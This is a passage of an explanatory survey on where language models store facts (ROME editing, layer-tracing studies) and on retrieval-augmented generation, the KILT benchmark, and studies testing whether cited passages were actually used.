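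That vector already includes everything the earlier layers have added, so the researchers also restored the feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the same token, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring the attention blocks 1.6. They restored ten neighboring layers at a time because restoring a single block generally had a negligible effect, so even the best-known evidence that facts have a location pointed to a range of layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact.

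They tested this by writing a new fact into one layer. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix **W** of a feed-forward block as a table in which a key vector **k** retrieves a value vector **Wk**. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Compute a key **k\*** for the Space Needle by averaging the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over several short contexts.
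2. Search for a value **v\*** that makes the model predict "Paris" when the block outputs it, while changing the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace **W** with **Ŵ** = **W** + **Λ**(**C**⁻¹**k\***)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v\*** − **Wk\***) / ((**C**⁻¹**k\***)ᵀ**k\***).

Multiplying **Ŵ** by **k\*** gives exactly **v\***, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix **C**, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that ordinary sentences produce and helps limit how much the edit changes what those keys retrieve.

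Each CounterFact record supplies a false fact to insert, such as that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow instead of Ankara. It also includes paraphrased prompts, whose answers should change with the fact, and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same. The table gives the percentage of cases, over 7,500 records, in which GPT-2 XL ranked the desired answer above the other one.

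| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training at one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed the fact in nearly every wording and did little harm to what the model said about similar subjects. Some edits also carried over into free text. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the blocks in those layers store the facts.

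### Editing works where tracing finds little

The earlier match between tracing and editing was based on averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on individual facts, using 652 from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits were slightly less successful when tracing showed a larger effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero.

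The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results brought this to 94.8. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

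They argued that tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Since each layer adds to a running total, a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. The tracing results still stand, but Meng and colleagues can no longer cite ROME's success as confirmation of them. Editing practice has changed little, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that mainstream methods still rewrite the second matrix in early feed-forward blocks.

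### Several layers, and more than one set of them

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) look for the smallest set of layers needed to retrieve a fact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first find the layer where the model finishes processing Merkel's name. To do so, they copy the name's vectors from one layer into all the later ones, so that the vectors stop changing, and look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". In the paper's illustration, this is layer 9.

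They then try to leave out layers below that point, using a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The omitted layers receive the activations for Gates, while Merkel's vectors skip them. When her starting vectors go straight to layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump is too long. When they go straight to layer 4, it answers "German". From layer 4, the search can skip ahead to layer 8.

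The researchers ran this search on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model that it answered correctly. They then searched again without the upper limit to see whether later layers could substitute for the earlier ones. The layer counts below leave out the lookup of the starting vectors.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
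| Average number of layers a fact needs | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Facts whose set skips at least one layer | 33.1% (about 660) | 78.6% (about 1,570) |
| Facts with an alternative set | 80.1% (about 1,600) | 82.7% (about 1,650) |
| Average last layer, first set | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Both models typically need several layers to recall a fact. The evidence that these layers are not adjacent is strong only for Qwen, since two thirds of LLaMA's sets of necessary layers have no gaps. A layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may extract part of the answer from the weights, but it may also only prepare the vector for a later layer or put the answer into a usable form.

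The alternative sets are better evidence against a single location, because a different combination of layers can still produce the answer. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one set to the end of the other. Their search doesn't try every combination, so there may be more alternatives than they found. However, they found these sets by interfering with the network, and they don't know whether a model uses the later layers this way without interference.

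They suggest that this explains Hase and colleagues' result. If the name's vector has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed by changing one of them, wherever the fact is stored.

A model may recognize a subject in a smaller part of the network than it uses to recall facts about it. Yona and colleagues looked for single neurons that respond to a particular person, place or thing however the prompt is worded. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for each of 200 popular subjects, nearly always in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama cut a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. The researchers found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 subjects, but the evidence was weaker in the other six models. The Obama neuron gives access to many facts about him rather than storing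 one, and those facts may still be spread over many layers.

### Storage without a record

The weights store facts in the sense that the models recalled them without any text to consult. But none of these experiments found anything in a network equivalent to a record in a knowledge base. ROME changes an answer by altering a matrix that the model also uses for every other subject, and the old fact may survive elsewhere in the network. Hochman and colleagues didn't edit their models, so it is unknown whether an alternative set of layers could still produce the old answer after an edit.

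The edits also work in only one direction. A program can search a triple from either end, but Meng and colleagues reported that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This fits the audit of GPT-4.1's knowledge base, in which most marriages appeared under only one of the partners. Someone who corrects a fact therefore has to try many prompts, in both directions, to find out what changed.

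## KILT: answers that must come with their evidence

Facts are easier to correct if they stay in a collection of text outside the model, because a person can edit a page. A reader who doubts an answer can also check the page it came from. In 2020 the LAMA researchers began working on this approach.

### Giving BERT something to read

In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) retested BERT-large on LAMA's Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD questions, adding a short passage to each question but giving the model no further training. In one version, the passage was the first paragraph that DrQA's search component found. In another, it was the Wikipedia snippet that comes with each LAMA fact, which often contains the answer.

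Average P@1 rose from 30.5 percent without a passage to 42.8 with the retrieved paragraph and 63.6 with the snippet. For dates of birth, which BERT-large had almost never recalled, P@1 rose from 1.4 percent to 43.1 with the paragraph and 98.1 with the snippet. DrQA averaged 27.2 percent, although it was trained on SQuAD.

The researchers also tried misleading passages, each about a different subject with a different answer. These lowered BERT-large's score by only half a point when special markers separated the passage from the question, but by 12.4 points without the markers. Petroni and colleagues suggested that BERT had learned to ignore unrelated text through its second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another.

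Giving the model a retrieved paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one for 17.2 percent of the T-REx questions, but in about a fifth of those cases the paragraph didn't contain the answer. It may have helped the model produce something it had already learned, or just narrowed the possible answers.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

BERT could fill a gap with one word. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* introduced a system, RAG, that writes answers of any length and learns to search as it learns to answer. It works in three steps:

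1. An encoder based on BERT turns each of 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, 100 words long, into a vector **d**(z). The system stores these in an index.
2. A second encoder turns the question x into a vector **q**(x). The system retrieves the few chunks whose vectors best match it, and gives each a probability p(z | x) proportional to exp(**d**(z)ᵀ**q**(x)).
3. BART, a text-writing model with about 400 million parameters, reads the question with each chunk in turn. The probability of an answer y is its average over the chunks, weighted by how well each one matched:

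p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Training adjusts BART and the question encoder to make the right answers more probable. It doesn't require labels for the right chunk, because it raises the retrieval scores of chunks that make the right answer more likely. The system's owner can update its knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining the model.

However, BART still has the knowledge stored in its parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. In another test, a variant of RAG that reweighs the chunks for every token wrote a sentence naming two Ernest Hemingway novels. The chunk that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most weight when the system began that title, but not afterwards, and BART could finish the title without any chunk. A single sentence from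 RAG can therefore draw on both the retrieved chunks and BART's stored knowledge, and the list of chunks doesn't show which words came from which source.

### One Wikipedia for eleven datasets

Researchers already had many datasets for knowledge-intensive tasks, meaning tasks for which even a person would need to consult a large body of information. But the datasets relied on different versions of Wikipedia, or on other texts, so a team had to build a new index for almost every test. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, tied eleven of them to one copy of Wikipedia, dated August 1, 2019, with 5.9 million articles. Four of the LAMA paper's seven authors took part. The datasets cover five tasks:

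- Fact checking (FEVER): decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.
- Entity linking (AIDA CoNLL-YAGO, WNED-WIKI and WNED-CWEB): give the title of the Wikipedia page for a name marked in a text.
- Slot filling (T-REx and Zero Shot RE): supply the object for a subject and relation.
- Question answering (Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and ELI5): answer with anything from a name to a paragraph.
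- Dialogue (Wizard of Wikipedia): write the next remark in an informed conversation.

Together they contain about 3.2 million instances, though T-REx, the main source of LAMA's facts, accounts for some 70 percent of these.

Each instance comes with its provenance, the Wikipedia passages that contain the evidence for the answer. The original evidence came from other versions of Wikipedia, so the researchers had to find it again in theirs. Their program looked up the page, following redirects where the title had changed, and searched it for the passage most similar to the original, as measured by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words and runs from 0 to 1. If any piece of evidence scored below 0.5, the program removed that answer from the validation and test data. This removed an average of 18 percent of that data for tasks other than entity linking.

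The procedure leaves only questions that the chosen Wikipedia snapshot can answer. The researchers also dropped FEVER's third category, claims with too little information to judge. KILT therefore can't test whether a system detects when it lacks evidence.

### The KILT score

A system submits an answer and a ranked list of Wikipedia pages. If the evidence for an answer is spread over R pages, and r of them are among the system's top R, then

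R-precision = r / R

Where several sets of pages would each be enough, the best result counts. The KILT score keeps the usual score *s* for an answer only if R-precision is 1, and averages over all N questions:

KILT score = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · [R-precisionᵢ = 1]

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Depending on the task, the usual score may be accuracy, an exact match with the expected words, or a measure of overlap for longer texts.

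HotpotQA questions always need two pages. Suppose one asks where a film's director was born, so the evidence is the film's page and the director's page. If a system names the right town but ranks the film's page first, an unrelated page second and the director's page third, its R-precision is 1/2 and its KILT score for the question is 0, even if it took the answer from the director's page.

### What the first systems scored

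The table compares BART on its own with RAG, after training on each dataset. All scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | BART, usual score | RAG, usual score | RAG, R-precision | RAG, KILT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 78.9 | 86.3 | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| AIDA CoNLL-YAGO | 77.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| T-REx | 45.1 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 23.1 |
| Zero Shot RE | 9.1 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 44.4 | 59.5 | 32.7 |
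| HotpotQA | 15.4 | 27.0 | 30.6 | 3.2 |
| TriviaQA | 32.4 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| ELI5 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 12.9 | 13.1 | 57.8 | 8.8 |

Retrieval doubled the score on Natural Questions and helped even more on Zero Shot RE, whose test relations don't occur in its training data. RAG lost about a quarter of its credit on Natural Questions and nearly nine tenths on HotpotQA when its answers also had to come with evidence. It probably found one of the two HotpotQA pages much more often than it found both, since R-precision gives half credit for one.

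Requiring evidence can also change which system scores higher. On FEVER, a BERT classifier that read retrieved passages judged only 69.7 percent of the claims correctly, far fewer than RAG. But it re-ranked the pages by how clearly they confirmed or refuted the claim, and its KILT score was 58.6, compared with RAG's 53.5.

In entity linking, BART beat RAG on two of the three datasets, and RAG led by only two points on the third. BART often needed only to copy the marked name or add a few words, turning "Galatasaray" into "Galatasaray S.K. (football)". The page is both the answer and the evidence in this task, so a correct title earns full credit for provenance. BART's KILT score on AIDA CoNLL-YAGO therefore equals its accuracy, 77.6, even though BART retrieves nothing.

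### Missing labels and borrowed evidence

Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that their provenance labels might be incomplete, because the same information can appear on several Wikipedia pages. A system can therefore lose all credit for citing a good page that nobody had labeled. To reduce the problem, they paid workers to judge more passages for two of the datasets. This raised the average number of accepted pages per question on Natural Questions from 1 to 1.57. The workers often disagreed about what counts as evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, was 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for ELI5.

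The low KILT scores are therefore hard to interpret. On T-REx, RAG gets 59.2 percent of answers right but receives KILT credit for only 23.1 percent. Some of the correct answers that lost credit may have come from memory, since BART gets 45.1 percent right without retrieval. Others may have been based on pages that weren't labeled as evidence.

The researchers also warned that a system's evidence could come from somewhere else, even another system, and that this would be hard to detect. A team could have one program answer from memory and another search for pages, then submit the two results together. The score shows whether the pages support the answer, but not whether the system used them to produce it.

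### Good answers from random pages

A year later, a system at the top of the leaderboard turned out to have this problem, though its builders had not meant to cheat. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built the system, described in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It retrieved seven passages from Wikipedia and generated an answer with them as input. The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and ran it again.

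The answers based on random passages were about as good as those based on retrieved ones. Their scores on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, were 24.20 and 24.42 respectively. Human judges preferred the answers based on retrieved passages in 40 percent of comparisons and those based on random passages in 33 percent. When a setting was changed to make the writing more varied, the judges slightly preferred the answers based on random passages.

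The system ranked a labeled page first for only about one test question in ten, but poor retrieval doesn't explain this pattern, which held even for questions where the system had found the right page. Krishna and colleagues pointed instead to overlap between the training and validation questions. In a sample of 300 validation questions, 81 percent had a paraphrase in the training set, so the system could often answer without Wikipedia.

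ROUGE-L was also a bad measure of such answers. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation data, more than RAG's 16.1. The winning system scored 24.4 and the longest human answers 21.2, although judges preferred the human answers by 68 percent to 14. The human comparisons also support the finding about random passages, so it doesn't depend on ROUGE-L, but it applies to one dataset with unusual flaws. Krishna and colleagues thought the problem might be smaller for short answers, which often appear word for word on the supporting page.

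### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

Short answers don't remove the problem, because a model may already know a date that also appears in the passage it cites. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested which source a model had used. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved text, replaced it throughout the text with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has relied on the passages, and one that repeats the original has relied on memory. The researchers set aside most answers that contained both numbers or neither.

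They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The share of citable claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 15.7 percent in Llama, and was 13.3 percent in the largest Qwen model. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

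These rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years instead of their usual 18 to 40, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 13.3 to 8.5 percent. When they moved them by more than a century, it rose to 17.6 percent. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have used the original passage when the date was right, so the test can overcount reliance on memory. Rejecting the date may also be the better response. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers often included the false number, the remembered one and a note that the source seemed wrong.

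Models usually followed the text even when they knew the original fact. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the falsified passage for 191 of those. *MemoReason* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Models reasoned less well when its documents described fictitious variants of real cases, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones.

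A common way to check citations is to have another model judge whether the passage implies the claim. In this experiment, such checks did no better than chance at detecting whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues' explanation was that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is a good argument about ordinary text, where a passage can fully support a claim it had no part in producing. It doesn't explain their own result, because their edits had made the passages contradict the claims from memory. The checkers apparently overlooked the changed numbers, which is a separate weakness.

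Comparing a model's predictions with and without the passages worked better, but more than half of the warnings were still false alarms. Training models by rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to help either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared two search agents trained this way with the models they started from and found no clear change in how faithfully they cited.

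### How researchers use KILT now

KILT is still used, more often as a source of data than as a contest. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, lists it as a way to evaluate answers and evidence together. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a new method on KILT's text for fact checking, slot filling and dialogue. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes KILT as encouraging models "to cite the passages they used", but KILT's score cannot check whether they do.

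*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 combinations of dataset, search method and language model, using 10,000 questions each from FEVER, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Retrieval counts as successful only if the five retrieved documents include all the relevant ones. This is as strict as KILT about completeness but more lenient about rank. A model can also decline to answer, and it behaves as desired if it answers correctly when retrieval succeeds and declines when retrieval fails.

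With one search method on Natural Questions, the three models answered 23.9, 24.2 and 24.3 percent of the questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy score would hardly separate them. But they behaved as desired in 16.4, 41.4 and 49.6 percent of cases. Apertus 8B, the model with 16.4 percent, almost never declined to answer. This measure includes cases where evidence is missing, which KILT had excluded, but it also lowers a model's score for answering correctly from memory. Whether that is fair depends on whether the user needs to be able to check the answer.

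### Training a model to know less

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to train models that remember as little as possible. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for each name throughout a document. When someone uses the model, the program also replaces the names in every question and passage, then puts them back into the answer.

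An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens of text, answered 34.7 percent of LAMA questions from memory, while its knowledgeless counterpart answered 3.9 percent. Much of that drop follows from the design, since the prompt "PERSON1 was born in ___" doesn't identify the person. Comparing the models when both had the relevant text is more informative. The knowledgeless one scored 48.5 and the ordinary one 43.2. In a larger run with retrieved Wikipedia passages, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary one, and declined to answer 19 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent.

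Cohen and colleagues trained small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, on at most 20 billion tokens of text, and tuned them for each test. The program missed 10 to 13 percent of the names and was designed to keep dates and numbers, the kind of fact that Abbas and colleagues had falsified.
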